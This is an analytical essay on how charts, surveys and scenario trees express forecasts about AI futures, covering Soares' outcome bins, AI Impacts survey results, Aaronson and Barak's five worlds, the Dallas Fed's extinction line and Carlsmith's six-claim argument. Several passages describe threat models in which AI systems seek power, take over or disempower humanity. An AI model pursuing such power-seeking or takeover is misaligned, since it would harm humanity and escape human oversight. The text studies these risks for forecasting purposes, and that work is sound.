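The two tests divide the takeovers that humans survive. A takeover that passes both gets rank 7, one that passes only the first gets rank 8, and one that fails both gets rank 11. To combine people's interests, the first test uses a majority and the second an average, so a world where 51% of people are glad to be alive and 49% wish they were dead passes the first.

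The author, who is "largely utilitarian", ranks the outcomes by personal preference and accepts the average person's quality of life as a measure of a world. Neither test includes animals or AIs, although the question about their welfare separates rank 1 from rank 4. The author marks rank 4 down because factory farms would still exist in many of those worlds. Yet the author ranks a world without superintelligence third, even though it might well keep factory farms too, since they exist today.

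The author also admits that the categories overlap in moral value. Each one covers many worlds, so the ranking can at most compare typical ones. For example, a superintelligence under the sole control of generous people (rank 5) could be better than a decentralised world with a lot of misuse (rank 2). Readers who agree about every event in a story can also rank it differently because they disagree about its value. One reader would put the ending of *Friendship is Optimal*, in which an AI moves humanity into a simulated world of ponies, at rank 7, but thought that others could put it at 8, 10 or 11.

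Numbering the outcomes from 1 to 12 can also lead readers to do arithmetic with the ranks, which is not valid because the ranks give only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. A coin toss between ranks 1 and 12 has an average rank of 6.5, and so does a coin toss between ranks 6 and 7, but few people would be indifferent between a gamble on eutopia or torture and a gamble on two middling futures.

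### Futures that do not last

Ranking endgames makes sense only if the future settles into a lasting state. The author looks 100 to 200 years or more ahead and expects that by then science will have slowed and, in many of the worlds, a superintelligence's stable values will keep human lives steady. A commenter objected that a major catastrophe is an event, and that civilisation could recover from it and move into one of the other categories. The author agreed that catastrophe was an outlier and described the endgames as conditions that would dominate for centuries or a millennium.

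Sorting outcomes into only two categories makes the problem worse. One chart of the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's forecasts divided the future into "good" and "irreversibly messed up". A commenter replied that some futures fit neither category, such as an AI-backed dictatorship under one immortal person, which would not be good while it lasted but would not be irreversible if it ended after a thousand years.

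The commenter imagined a 10% chance of utopia until the stars go cold and a 90% chance of the thousand-year dictatorship, followed by another draw. If the odds are the same on every draw, humanity is certain to reach utopia eventually, after an average of nine dictatorships, or 9,000 years. That is less than a thousandth of 1% of a billion good years. Someone who cares about the total would call this an excellent future, while someone who cares about the next ten generations would call it a 90% chance of disaster. The commenter concluded that humanity should slow down and try to improve the odds, which calling this future "good" would discourage. A third category for long but temporary dystopias would accommodate this case, as would separate scores for the next century and the long run.

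### Bins with probabilities

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a finer set of bins in 2022. From best to worst, they are Strong Utopia, Weak Utopia, Pretty Good, Conscious Meh, Unconscious Meh, Weak Dystopia and Strong Dystopia. Strong Utopia realises at least 95% of the future's potential value. He distinguishes the others by concrete benchmarks, such as a universe full of lives about as good as a human life in 2022.

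Each account of who shapes the future, including humans who never build advanced AI, aliens, and a misaligned AI, has its own set of probabilities across the bins, which preserves the conditional probabilities that a single bar of totals loses. If a misaligned superintelligence takes over, Soares is highly confident of Unconscious Meh, a universe with almost no minds in it. One reader, surprised by that confidence, gave Unconscious Meh 60%, Conscious Meh 10% and Weak Dystopia 30%. Before taking other people's views into account, the reader would have split the probability about evenly between Unconscious Meh and Weak Dystopia. The reader argued that developers often train AI on goals close to human ones, such as predicting what people will do, and that an AI pursuing a distorted version of such a goal might fill the universe with minds that suffer.

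A traffic-light picture would show both forecasts as solid red. The bins show that Soares expects something close to an empty universe, while the reader sees a large chance of something worse than an empty one.

In its surveys, the research group AI Impacts asks AI researchers to assume that high-level machine intelligence (machines that outperform humans at every task) will exist at some point, and to divide 100% among five bins, each a kind of long-run impact on humanity. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents and is the newest with published results. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 edition with results "coming soon", but in November 2026 *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) still compared chatbots' answers with those of the 2023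 researchers.

*AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* gives these results for the 2,704 people who answered the five-value question:

| Overall impact | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as a rapid rise in human flourishing | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

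The medians add up to only 75%, the problem that led LEAP to report averages instead. Grace and colleagues also drew 800 randomly chosen answers side by side, with one vertical bar per person. Such a chart can show mixed feelings that averages hide. In their survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

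The survey ranks five outcomes from best to worst but doesn't measure how much better or worse each one is, so it can't show whether researchers expect AI to be good overall. If we score the outcomes +2, +1, 0, −1 and −2, the mean answer is +0.39. If we treat extinction as far worse than the other outcomes and score it −10, the mean falls to −0.33. The mean turns negative once extinction scores below about −6.3. Readers have to choose the scores themselves, because the researchers gave only probabilities.

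The meaning of "extremely bad" is itself uncertain. In the same survey, 1,321 researchers gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Kauk reports a mean of 16.2%, well above the mean of 9% for all extremely bad outcomes, although both medians were 5%. The survey assigned the extinction question at random, and the gap is much too large to be chance. Some researchers may think humanity could lose power without the result being extremely bad. The question format may also matter, since people who are unsure may lean towards 50% when giving a single probability and towards 20% each when dividing 100% among five boxes.

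### One peak or two

The five mean probabilities are highest for "on balance good" and fall on either side. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a different view, common among people who expect superintelligence, that outcomes are effectively all-or-nothing and depend on whether humanity solves alignment. Drawn as a curve over the value of the future, that view has one peak near 0% and another near 100%, with little between them.

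*Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution*, a blog essay, compares a rough sketch of this curve with its author's own, which has much more weight in the middle. The author expects the future, like the present, to be a compromise among many parties. AI will probably improve gradually, so weaker systems will have changed the world, and on balance made it more resilient, before any system could permanently disempower humanity. Its abilities will be uneven, so systems that are superhuman at mathematics will not be superhuman at everything else. People will also find it easier to trade with AIs than the all-or-nothing story implies.

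These reasons weaken the case for a peak at zero. The peak at 100% needs a separate argument. The author argues that alignment may be fairly easy, but that humanity is unlikely to use it for anything as ambitious as working out what everyone would want on ideal reflection and then pursuing that. Most of this is a list of expectations without supporting evidence, and the author calls it "quick and dirty".

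Compromise does not always lead to the middle of the axis. *Stratified Utopia* describes a future in which everyday values, such as raising children and going to parties, get the resources near Earth, while more exotic ones, such as maximising total wellbeing, get the distant galaxies. Because the two sets of values call for different resources, both could be almost fully satisfied. If two groups want the same resources and split them equally, each may get half of what it wants. The shape of the curve therefore depends on how much people's values conflict as well as how many parties share power.

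The shape of a probability distribution matters even when its average stays the same. A 70% chance of a perfect future and a 30% chance of a worthless one has an expected value of 70% of a perfect future, and so does a narrow hump centred on 70%. All the possible improvement in the first case comes from preventing the worthless future, while the second has no catastrophe to prevent and can only be improved by making a fairly good future better.

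### Surviving and flourishing

In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), William MacAskill distinguishes two ways to improve the future. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a future of roughly zero value, such as one caused by extinction or permanent disempowerment. "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if we avoid that outcome, as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future.

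MacAskill uses illustrative figures, close to his own views, of 80% for Surviving and 10% for Flourishing. The expected value of the future is then 80% × 10%, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk to survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72 percentage points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival.

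The general formula, with S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, is:

ratio = [S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F]

The ratio multiplies the odds of surviving by the odds against flourishing, here 4 × 9, or 36. If Surviving were 95% and Flourishing 5%, it would be 19 × 19, or 361, and at 99% and 1% it would be 99 × 99, or 9,801. With the original figure for Surviving, the ratio would fall to 4 if Flourishing were 50%, and work on survival would have the greater scale if Flourishing were 90%. MacAskill considers flourishing more neglected than survival but probably harder to influence. He thinks the two have roughly similar priority and does not conclude that flourishing deserves 36 times the effort.

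His case therefore depends heavily on the 10%. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, from the same series of essays, defines such numbers with a gamble, much as philosophers define degrees of belief with a bet. Future X is twice as good as future Y if getting Y for certain is worth exactly as much as a 50% chance of X and a 50% chance of extinction a few centuries from now. This makes distances along the axis meaningful and sets its zero at extinction.

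By the same reasoning, a future worth 10% of the best is as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best and a 90% chance of extinction. Someone offered a secure, happy future for humanity might refuse to swap it for that gamble, even if the chance of the best rose to 50%. That person values the secure future at more than half of the best possible, so they should not accept 10% as its score. The comparison is also hard to make because, as Forethought acknowledges, we have almost no idea what the best feasible futures would look like.

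MacAskill places outcomes on a line from existential catastrophe at 0 to a near-best future at 1. He puts the present day near the bottom, along with a "common-sense utopia", a society like ours but with abundance and without its most obvious flaws. Many of the compromises that the bimodality sceptic puts in the middle might fall close to 0 on this line.

Suppose someone spreads her probability evenly over an axis that scores futures from 0 to 1, then rescales the axis by raising each score to the fourth power. The futures stay in the same order, but one that scored 0.5 now scores about 0.06, and 56% of her probability falls in the lowest tenth of the axis. Her curve now has a tall peak near zero, although she expects the same things to happen. Two people who disagree about the number of peaks should therefore check that they are using the same scale before treating this as a disagreement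 about AI.

The single figure for Flourishing also doesn't show how value is distributed across the surviving futures. It could be 10% because every surviving future is mediocre, or because one in ten is perfect and the rest are nearly worthless.

### Whose values the scale uses

Respondents to the researcher survey judge the impact on humanity by their own idea of good. The survey's neutral point appears to be no overall change, whereas Forethought's zero is extinction, so the same future can be "on balance bad" in the survey and well above zero on Forethought's line. Forethought allows for different moral views and suggests that people who reject objective moral facts can read "correct" as what they would prefer after ideal reflection. But its marker for the present day counts only human lives. A person who believes that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs human flourishing could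 put the present below zero.

Whether human extinction counts as the worst outcome can depend on how much value the picture gives to AIs' lives. *The standard case for delaying AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that AIs could drive humans to extinction and then build an intergalactic civilisation, so some future moral value could remain. A reader who accepts this could count human extinction as "Surviving" on Forethought's definition if the AIs' lives were good enough. The same future would be tenth in the endgames ranking, under "Everyone dies".

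AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) treats such reasoning as dangerous. It reports that the now-closed Future of Humanity Institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life originating on Earth, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans specifically. If blissful AIs replaced humanity, that would be a catastrophe in terms of hx-risk but close to harmless in terms of x-risk. The essay argues that many influential people at AI companies lean towards maximising total wellbeing, an aim most of the public rejects, and that these people might gamble with human survival. Its evidence about the companies is mainly personal connections and one researcher's estimate that about 10% of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI would be morally superior. However, a utilitarian can also want humans to survive and stay in control, because AIs may have no feelings,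 or bad ones.

The essay's example shows that values can change the order of outcomes as well as the distances between them. Three possible outcomes are a flourishing human society that contains some suffering, a universe of blissful AIs without humans, and a universe without any minds. Someone who puts human survival first prefers the human society. Someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing may prefer the AIs. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering prefers either of the other two outcomes to the human society.

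Less extreme views that give suffering extra weight can rank outcomes in the usual order and still reverse a decision. A gamble might offer an 80% chance of a good future worth +1, a 19% chance of an empty one worth 0, and a 1% chance of one full of suffering. If the future full of suffering scores −1, the gamble is worth +0.79. If it scores −100, the gamble is worth −0.2, which is worse than an empty universe. Forethought's line runs from 0 to 1, so it cannot show scores below zero, although MacAskill counts such futures under Flourishing, where they lower the average.

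## What do charts show when probability is left out, or made an axis?

Forecasters can name possible futures, and even rank them from best to worst, without estimating how likely any of them is. In their April 2023 blog post *Five Worlds of AI*, the theoretical computer scientists Aaronson and Barak gave five futures memorable names but declined to assign odds. They borrowed the format from a 1995 paper in their field, in which Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in how hard certain mathematical problems are to solve.

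### Five worlds and three questions

The LessWrong post *Five Worlds of AI by Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak*, which links to the original, sets out the worlds as a nested list. The list splits first on whether AI fizzles, then on whether civilisation recognisably continues, and finally on whether the result is good.

| World | Answers that lead to it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam | AI has some impact but disappoints, as nuclear power did |
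| Futurama | No fizzle, civilisation continues, good | AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, remains a tool and reduces poverty |
| AI-Dystopia | No fizzle, civilisation continues, bad | The same technology brings surveillance, mass job losses and a tiny rich elite |
| Singularia | No fizzle, civilisation does not continue, good | Self-improving AIs treat humans like benevolent gods |
| Paperclipalypse | No fizzle, civilisation does not continue, bad | Self-improving AIs cause human extinction |

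Impagliazzo's worlds correspond to mathematical conjectures that exclude each other, so at most one of them is real. Aaronson and Barak instead chose five extreme outcomes, and they allow that the future may mix several of them, move from one to another or match none. They add that some people might call a future Futurama while others call it AI-Dystopia. The five outcomes therefore overlap and leave gaps, so their probabilities would not have to add up to 100%.

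Aaronson and Barak also explained deeper doubts about odds in replies to readers. Aaronson said he could switch between a fairly optimistic view of superintelligence and a deeply pessimistic one, as people switch between seeing a duck and a rabbit in the same drawing. He mentioned "Knightian uncertainty", economists' term for uncertainty that nobody can put a probability on. Barak wrote that "there is really no space of probabilities here". One reader worried that people new to the subject would see five possibilities without odds and assume each had a 20% chance.

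Another reader, Daniel Paleka, objected to the categories themselves. In his view, Aaronson and Barak sort possible worlds by how they end and then describe one typical world from each category. The categories look separate because the five examples are very different from each other. Yet two nearly identical worlds could end very differently, perhaps because of one decision by one person. Paleka concluded that the classification doesn't help anyone act.

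Aaronson's replies support the first part of this objection, since he wrote that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is effectively a Singularia. The second part goes too far, because people can observe whether AI progress is stalling long before they know the eventual outcome, and the answer affects which regulations are worth having.

A third reader gave the worlds coordinates, scoring the amount of change from 0 to 2 and its value from −2 to +2. AI-Fizzle is at (0, 0), Futurama and AI-Dystopia are at (1, +1) and (1, −1), and Singularia and Paperclipalypse are at (2, +2) and (2, −2). None of the five is at (2, 0), where AI transforms civilisation in both good and bad ways, although the reader found such futures increasingly likely. Silver's chart has a similar gap in its top row because he considers those futures improbable. The gap among the five worlds means only that Aaronson and Barak didn't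 describe an example there.

### The odds that other people added

A commenter from Metaculus, a website that collects its users' probability forecasts, offered to supply the missing odds. On a set date, a small panel including Aaronson and Barak would vote on which world had come about, and Metaculus users would forecast the result. Barak joked that he had little hope for Metaculus if civilisation did not recognisably continue, and Aaronson declined the offer.

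Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) opened anyway on 22 January 2024, with an answer due on 1 January 2050. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, also has two markets, *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* and *Which AI future will we get?* The Metaculus figures below came from 230 forecasters as of July 2025, and the Manifold figures are undated.

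| World | Metaculus | First Manifold market | Second Manifold market |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | 11.8% | 10% | 6% |
| Futurama | 27.1% | 36% | 36% |
| AI-Dystopia | 24.7% | 9% | 9% |
| Singularia | 20% | 38% | 19% |
| Paperclipalypse | 16.5% | 7% | 30% |

By October 2025, 245 forecasters on Metaculus gave Futurama a 29.9% chance, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. AI-Dystopia was at 24.4% in another Metaculus reading with the same number of forecasters, so changes of a point or two mean little.

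The three questions show where the crowds disagree. On Metaculus, the chance of a bad result is 48% if civilisation recognisably continues (24.7 out of 51.8) and 45% if it doesn't (16.5 out of 36.5). On both Manifold markets, the chance of a bad result is 20% if civilisation continues. If it doesn't, the chance of Paperclipalypse is 16% on the first market and 61% on the second. Nearly all of the difference between the two markets comes from that last estimate.

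It is hard to know how much belief these numbers express. The first market depends on the opinions of Manifold's moderators in 2150, which is too late for anyone betting for profit, according to its description. The creator of the second calls it as much an opinion poll as a prediction market and plans to use the market's own probabilities as a guide to settling it. Traders may therefore be guessing what other traders will think. Metaculus users don't stake money, and the probabilities they give the five answers are all within nine percentage points of 20%. They may be that unsure, or they may have started from equal shares, as the worried reader expected.

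### What a cluster of dots means

Readers may treat the number of dots on a map of futures as a probability. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 futures, with human control on the horizontal axis and human wellbeing on the vertical one. Users can add eight routes to an AI takeover, for a total of 34. The accompanying text concludes from this pattern that "most scenarios involve surrendering control".

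That describes Globaia's list, not how likely humans are to surrender control, because Globaia chose which futures to include and how finely to divide them. Suppose 14 of the 26 futures, or 54%, involve surrendering control. Switching on the eight takeover routes raises the count to 22 out of 34, or 65%, without making any future more likely.

Dividing one future into several has the same effect. The physicist Max Tegmark's list of twelve AI futures includes a benevolent dictator, a protector god who hides from humans and a zookeeper who keeps some humans. A chart that grouped these three as "AI rules over humans" would show one dot instead of three.

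Counting Globaia's dots would show which kinds of future are more likely if each dot stood for a share of probability, as Silver's marks do. Globaia pairs each future with a story it echoes, so the clusters may partly reflect which futures storytellers have found interesting.

Globaia puts probabilities in a chart of p(doom) estimates, separate from its map. The chart includes AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, published in 2026, in which the median estimate was 10%, double the 2023 figure. Readers can't apply this 10% to the map because the researchers were not asked about the particular futures it shows.

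### The Dallas Fed's extinction line

In the comments on *Five Worlds of AI*, Barak suggested that changes in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces, might distinguish between a fizzle, a revolution and a singularity. One widely shared chart uses GDP to show both how large a change is and whether it is good, although GDP measures only the size.

Wynne and Derr published the chart in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time* in June 2025 and revised the article in November. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, a regional branch of the US central bank, but the article gives their own views, not the bank's. The chart plots US GDP per head from 1870 to 2024, then extends it to 2050 along four lines.

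| Line | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trend | AI is the latest of many technologies that keep living standards rising | Growth stays at about 1.9% a year |
| Modest boost | AI adds 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade | A few thousand dollars more per head in 2050 |
| Benign singularity | Machines learn to produce everything and scarcity ends | The line shoots upwards |
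| Extinction | Machines overtake humans, turn malevolent and wipe them out | The line drops to zero |

Wynne and Derr call the last two lines hypothetical and see "little empirical evidence" for putting much weight on either. They express this judgement about probability only in the text, so the chart doesn't show that its most dramatic lines are the ones they consider least supported.

The chart also leaves out most of the outcomes between the modest boost and the singularity. The modest boost is the lowest figure in a range from economists at Goldman Sachs, who estimated that AI could add between 0.3 and 3.0 percentage points a year to growth, with a median of 1.5. Moneywise's *Viral Dallas Fed chart shows 3 possible AI futures* notes that the chart doesn't show this range. Added to 1.9% annual growth for ten years, the lowest figure would make people about 3% richer than the trend, the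 median 16% and the highest 34%. Lines for the median and highest figures would fall in the empty space between the two scenarios.

Other possibilities belong in that space. In *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025), Barak considers whether AI could do for the United States what catching up with richer countries did for Japan after the Second World War. GDP would then double every decade, growing about 7% a year. Another missing possibility, which Moneywise reports from Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank, is that AI proves "a damp squib", the investment bubble deflates and productivity barely improves.

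Commentators read the chart in very different ways:

- Thornhill, in *Who’s right about AI*, called it startling and joked that central banks rarely model the economic impact of human extinction.
- Richey, in *Even the Fed Has Caught the Singularity Bug*, complained that no model, regression or spreadsheet lay behind the extreme lines, which he called "stories with axes". He thought that drawing them at all lent a central bank's authority to AI hype.
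- Huxiu's *达拉斯联储AI预测图引争议* (2026), on a Chinese business site, took the extinction line as a hint from the Dallas Fed that economists should now include such risks in their assessments.
- Rogelberg (2026), in *AI’s productivity gains are years away*, wrote in *Fortune* that Reid had pointed to "data" from the Dallas Fed showing three outcomes, one of them human extinction.

Wynne and Derr had said that they were not speaking for the bank and that there was no strong evidence for the extreme lines. Huxiu's reading and Rogelberg's choice of words suggest that people can still assume a line on an official-looking chart has official backing and strong evidence behind it.

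Several readers have noticed that the extinction line also has an arithmetic problem. GDP per head is output divided by population. Suppose 300 million people produce $30 trillion, or $100,000 each. If a catastrophe halves both population and output, GDP per head is still $100,000. If machines maintain output while half the people die, it doubles to $200,000, and if only one person survives, it reaches $30 trillion. If nobody survives, GDP per head is undefined because the population is zero.

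GDP per head falls towards zero only if output falls faster than population, which need not happen in a world of highly productive machines. The line makes more sense as a drawing of human welfare, which ends when humans do. Wynne and Derr use one axis for both wealth and desirability, but in this scenario wealth per head can stay high while desirability falls.

### Lines that come from a model

In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues avoid Richey's complaint by calculating every line. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the working paper in September 2026. It compares three scenarios with an economy without AI. By 2030, GDP is 1.6% higher under modest change, 8.3% under substantial change and 32% under extreme change.

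In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and the economy grows by 15% a year. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Compared with a world without AI, wages are 11.5% lower in cognitive jobs and 34% higher in other jobs. Workers' share of national income falls from 60% to 45%.

Each scenario is a set of inputs to the same model. The inputs include how many tasks AI affects, how widely people use it for those tasks, how much it improves each one, and how often it replaces workers instead of assisting them. The model also accounts for new tasks that only people can do and for how hard it is to change occupations.

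The model then combines the tasks into total output. It assumes that they are hard to substitute for one another, so slow tasks hold back the whole economy. Suppose AI makes half of all tasks ten times as productive and leaves the other half alone. If nobody moves between tasks, output becomes

1 / (0.5/10 + 0.5/1) = 1.82 times its old level.

A simple average of the two halves would give 5.5 times. The low result comes from setting the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another, at 0.5. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates fall both below and above one. A critic who prefers a higher figure can therefore see which assumption to change, which nobody can do with the singularity lines on the Dallas chart.

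But the model leaves out catastrophic risks, financial crises and rapid advances in robotics, and it cannot generate a singularity. The absence of an extinction line on Anthropic's charts is therefore not evidence about how likely extinction is.

Korinek and colleagues state that their scenarios are not predictions and attach no probabilities to them. Readers may still infer odds from the names, for example by taking "extreme", which describes the size of the change, to mean "unlikely". Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, argue that growth above 10% is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. In support, they mention that "even" Anthropic's model reaches double digits only in its extreme scenario. Yet they also report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks AI could push growth to 10–15%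 a year, roughly what that scenario describes.

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults about the model's inputs, such as when AI will manage various tasks and how widely people will use it. When they ran the model with the median answer to each question, the result was close to the middle scenario, substantial change. This shows that the scenario is near the middle of public opinion on each input. It doesn't give the scenario a probability, and perhaps no single respondent gave that combination of median answers.

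### The case for leaving out the odds

Planners often omit probabilities on purpose. *The future of AI*, by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), builds five scenarios based mainly on whether AI progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete. Each scenario has two endings. CFG chose the scenarios partly because they were diverse and thought-provoking, and it invites policymakers to "stress-test policies against a range of futures".

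Scenarios are useful without probabilities when one policy does well in all of them. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, would help if AI progress accelerates, and also if it stalls and criminals misuse freely available models. Leaving out probabilities also discourages planners from preparing only for the most likely scenario. People who think the uncertainty is Knightian (impossible to quantify), as Aaronson suggested it might be, would consider any percentages misleading.

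The method gives less help when a policy is worthwhile in some futures and wasteful in others. Suppose a government can expand unemployment insurance for $1 billion, which would bring no benefit under modest change and $10 billion in benefits under extreme change. If these are the only two possibilities, the expansion is worth the money when extreme change has more than a 10% chance. The stress test shows the costs and benefits in each future, but someone still has to judge whether the probability of extreme change is above 10%.

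In other cases, the scenarios justify opposite policies. Aaronson and Barak argue that preventing AI-Dystopia requires open science and action against monopolies, to keep a few companies or governments from controlling AI. A reader replied that if the real choice is between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, the same measures would be catastrophic because they would intensify the race to build dangerous systems. Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about where AI is heading can justify opposite regulations, so he wanted regulators to move slowly. *Five Worlds of AI* also says that the practical impact of regulation depends largely on which scenarios people consider most likely.

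Planners who give no percentages still judge likelihood when they decide which futures are plausible enough to include. CFG also states that "non-disruptive AI scenarios are unlikely". A reader can't tell whether "unlikely" means 5% or 30%, or check later how good the judgement was.

Without odds, a map also can't show how new evidence changes the likelihood of a scenario. In CFG's Plateau scenario, AI agents struggle with complex tasks and progress has largely stalled by late 2026. Moll and Imas, who are sceptical about explosive economic growth, wrote in September 2026 that an explosion in AI's capabilities was already happening. Plateau should now be considered less likely than when CFG published it, but it still takes up one fifth of the map.

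Scenario planning and forecasting can be combined. In 2023, Metaculus brought experienced forecasters and subject experts together for a two-day workshop that used both to evaluate policies for reducing AI risk. Scenarios can help a group notice possibilities it would otherwise miss, and forecasts can help it decide how much to spend on each.

### Probability as an axis

Unlike scenario planners, risk analysts often give likelihood its own axis. MIT's *Severity & Concern* shows the results of a Delphi study, in which experts usually answer a survey in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing a summary of the others'. The experts assessed 24 AI risks on five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic.

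Each point on the scatterplot is a risk. The horizontal axis shows its expected severity and the vertical axis shows how likely it is to cause significant harm, so the most worrying risks are at the top right. A line joins each point to a second marker, which shows the same risk in a future with "pragmatic mitigations". Kilian and colleagues (2023) likewise surveyed experts to classify AI scenarios by likelihood and impact.

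The probabilities on such a chart don't have to add up to 100%, because the risks don't exclude each other. All 24 could happen, or none. A new dot adds another risk to the list, whereas a new mark on Silver's chart would raise the probability of one outcome and lower the probabilities of the rest.

MIT's heatmap presents the assessments in more detail. Each row is a risk, each column is a level of severity, and a deeper colour means a larger share of expert responses fell in that cell. A final column gives the average, which, like the average of Silver's levels, treats the levels as equally spaced. Suppose half the responses for one risk are at level 1 and half at level 5, while all the responses for another are at level 3. Both risks have an average of 3, but only the first could be catastrophic. The heatmap shows this difference, which a single point for expected severity hides. Like LEAP's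 averages, the heatmap doesn't show whether the experts disagree with each other or are each unsure.

### How a grid can rank risks wrongly

Many organisations simplify further and use a risk matrix, a grid with a few bands each for likelihood and severity. The colour or rating of each cell shows which risks to tackle first. Louis Anthony Cox described the faults of these grids in a 2008 paper, and simple arithmetic is enough to demonstrate the main ones.

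A risk matrix might have likelihood bands of under 10%, 10–50% and over 50%, and severity bands of under 1,000 deaths, 1,000 to 1 million, and over 1 million. Suppose risk A has a 9% chance of killing 900,000 people, and risk B has an 11% chance of killing 1,100. Both are in the middle severity band, but B is in a higher likelihood band, so B can rank as more dangerous even though the expected number of deaths is 81,000 for A and 121 for B.

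This mistake happens because the bands are wide and the more severe risk is slightly less likely. Cox showed that when more severe risks tend to be less likely, a matrix can do worse than ranking the risks at random. Many AI risks seem to fit this pattern, since people generally expect small incidents to be much more common than catastrophes.

A single cell can also hold very different risks. In the middle cell of this matrix, expected deaths range from 100 (a 10% chance of 1,000) to 500,000 (a 50% chance of 1 million). Narrower bands reduce the problem, and a scatterplot with continuous axes removes it.

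Continuous axes don't settle where to put a risk that could be mild or severe. AI-assisted cyberattacks might have a 90% chance of causing some damage and a 1% chance of causing a disaster. One point cannot represent both, and separate points for "minor attacks" and "disastrous attacks" make the chart depend on how its maker groups events. The grouping can also change a risk's rating. On the matrix above, a danger with a 12% chance is in the middle band for likelihood. If the maker divides it into two dangers with a 6% chance each, both drop to the lowest band, although the overall risk is the same.

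## How does a scenario tree turn separate answers into the probability of an outcome?

A scenario tree divides the future into many parts and has two rules for recombining them. The probability of a path is the product of the conditional probabilities along it, and the probability of an outcome is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. A risk matrix has no rule for recombining parts, so it can understate a danger that its maker has divided in two.

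In the invented forecaster's tree, the two paths to catastrophe have probabilities of 18% and 2%, which add up to her 20%. For a tree with more questions, the calculation is:

P(outcome) = sum, over all paths to it, of P(first answer) × P(second answer, given the first) × P(third answer, given the first two) × …

Multiplying along a path is valid even when the events are not independent, because each probability in the tree is conditional on the earlier answers. Multiplying marginal probabilities is valid only for independent events. If the forecaster wrote her overall 20% for catastrophe on both branches, she would get 12% and 8%, which match her colleague's beliefs rather than her own. Adding the probabilities of paths is valid only if no future belongs to two paths, so the answers at each fork must not overlap. They must also leave no gaps, and both conditions apply to the outcomes too.

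### Carlsmith's six claims

The simplest scenario tree has only one path to the outcome of interest. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith used such a tree in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report first made public in April 2021 and later updated. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking and political strategy; that make and carry out plans; and that understand fairly accurately what they would gain by having power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness.

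Each probability in the second column assumes that all the claims above it are true.

| Claim about the world by 2070 | Probability | All claims so far are true | The chain breaks here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% | 31.2% |
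| Some systems in use seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The 40% for the fifth claim, permanent disempowerment, applies only to a world that has already built dangerous systems, put them to use and failed to prevent a disaster. Without those conditions, permanent disempowerment might seem very unlikely. Carlsmith points out that $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far from the loss of all human power. He thinks a world that had met the conditions might still recover, though it would be in serious trouble.

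The six breaks in the chain add up to 94.9%, but that is not the probability of a good future. The 8.1% in the fifth row, for example, consists of worlds where the trillion-dollar disaster has happened. A catastrophe can also happen after the chain has broken. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, and it might take over. Carlsmith therefore treats the product as a lower bound for catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI, and would add a percentage point or two for the routes it misses. He leaves out catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, because the AI is not seeking power for itself.

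In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He didn't say in his note which of the six probabilities had changed, and many combinations would produce that figure. Raising the third probability from 40% to 80% doubles the product, and so does raising the third and fifth to about 56% each. Raising the first alone is not enough, because a reader who is certain that APS systems will be possible, but accepts Carlsmith's other figures, should put the product at only 7.9%.

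Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, an Oxford University Press volume. Its conclusion compares advanced AI to a second advanced species that humans may be unable to control. In the original, he warned that the number of premises might affect the result, because people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability.

### Christiano's overlapping figures

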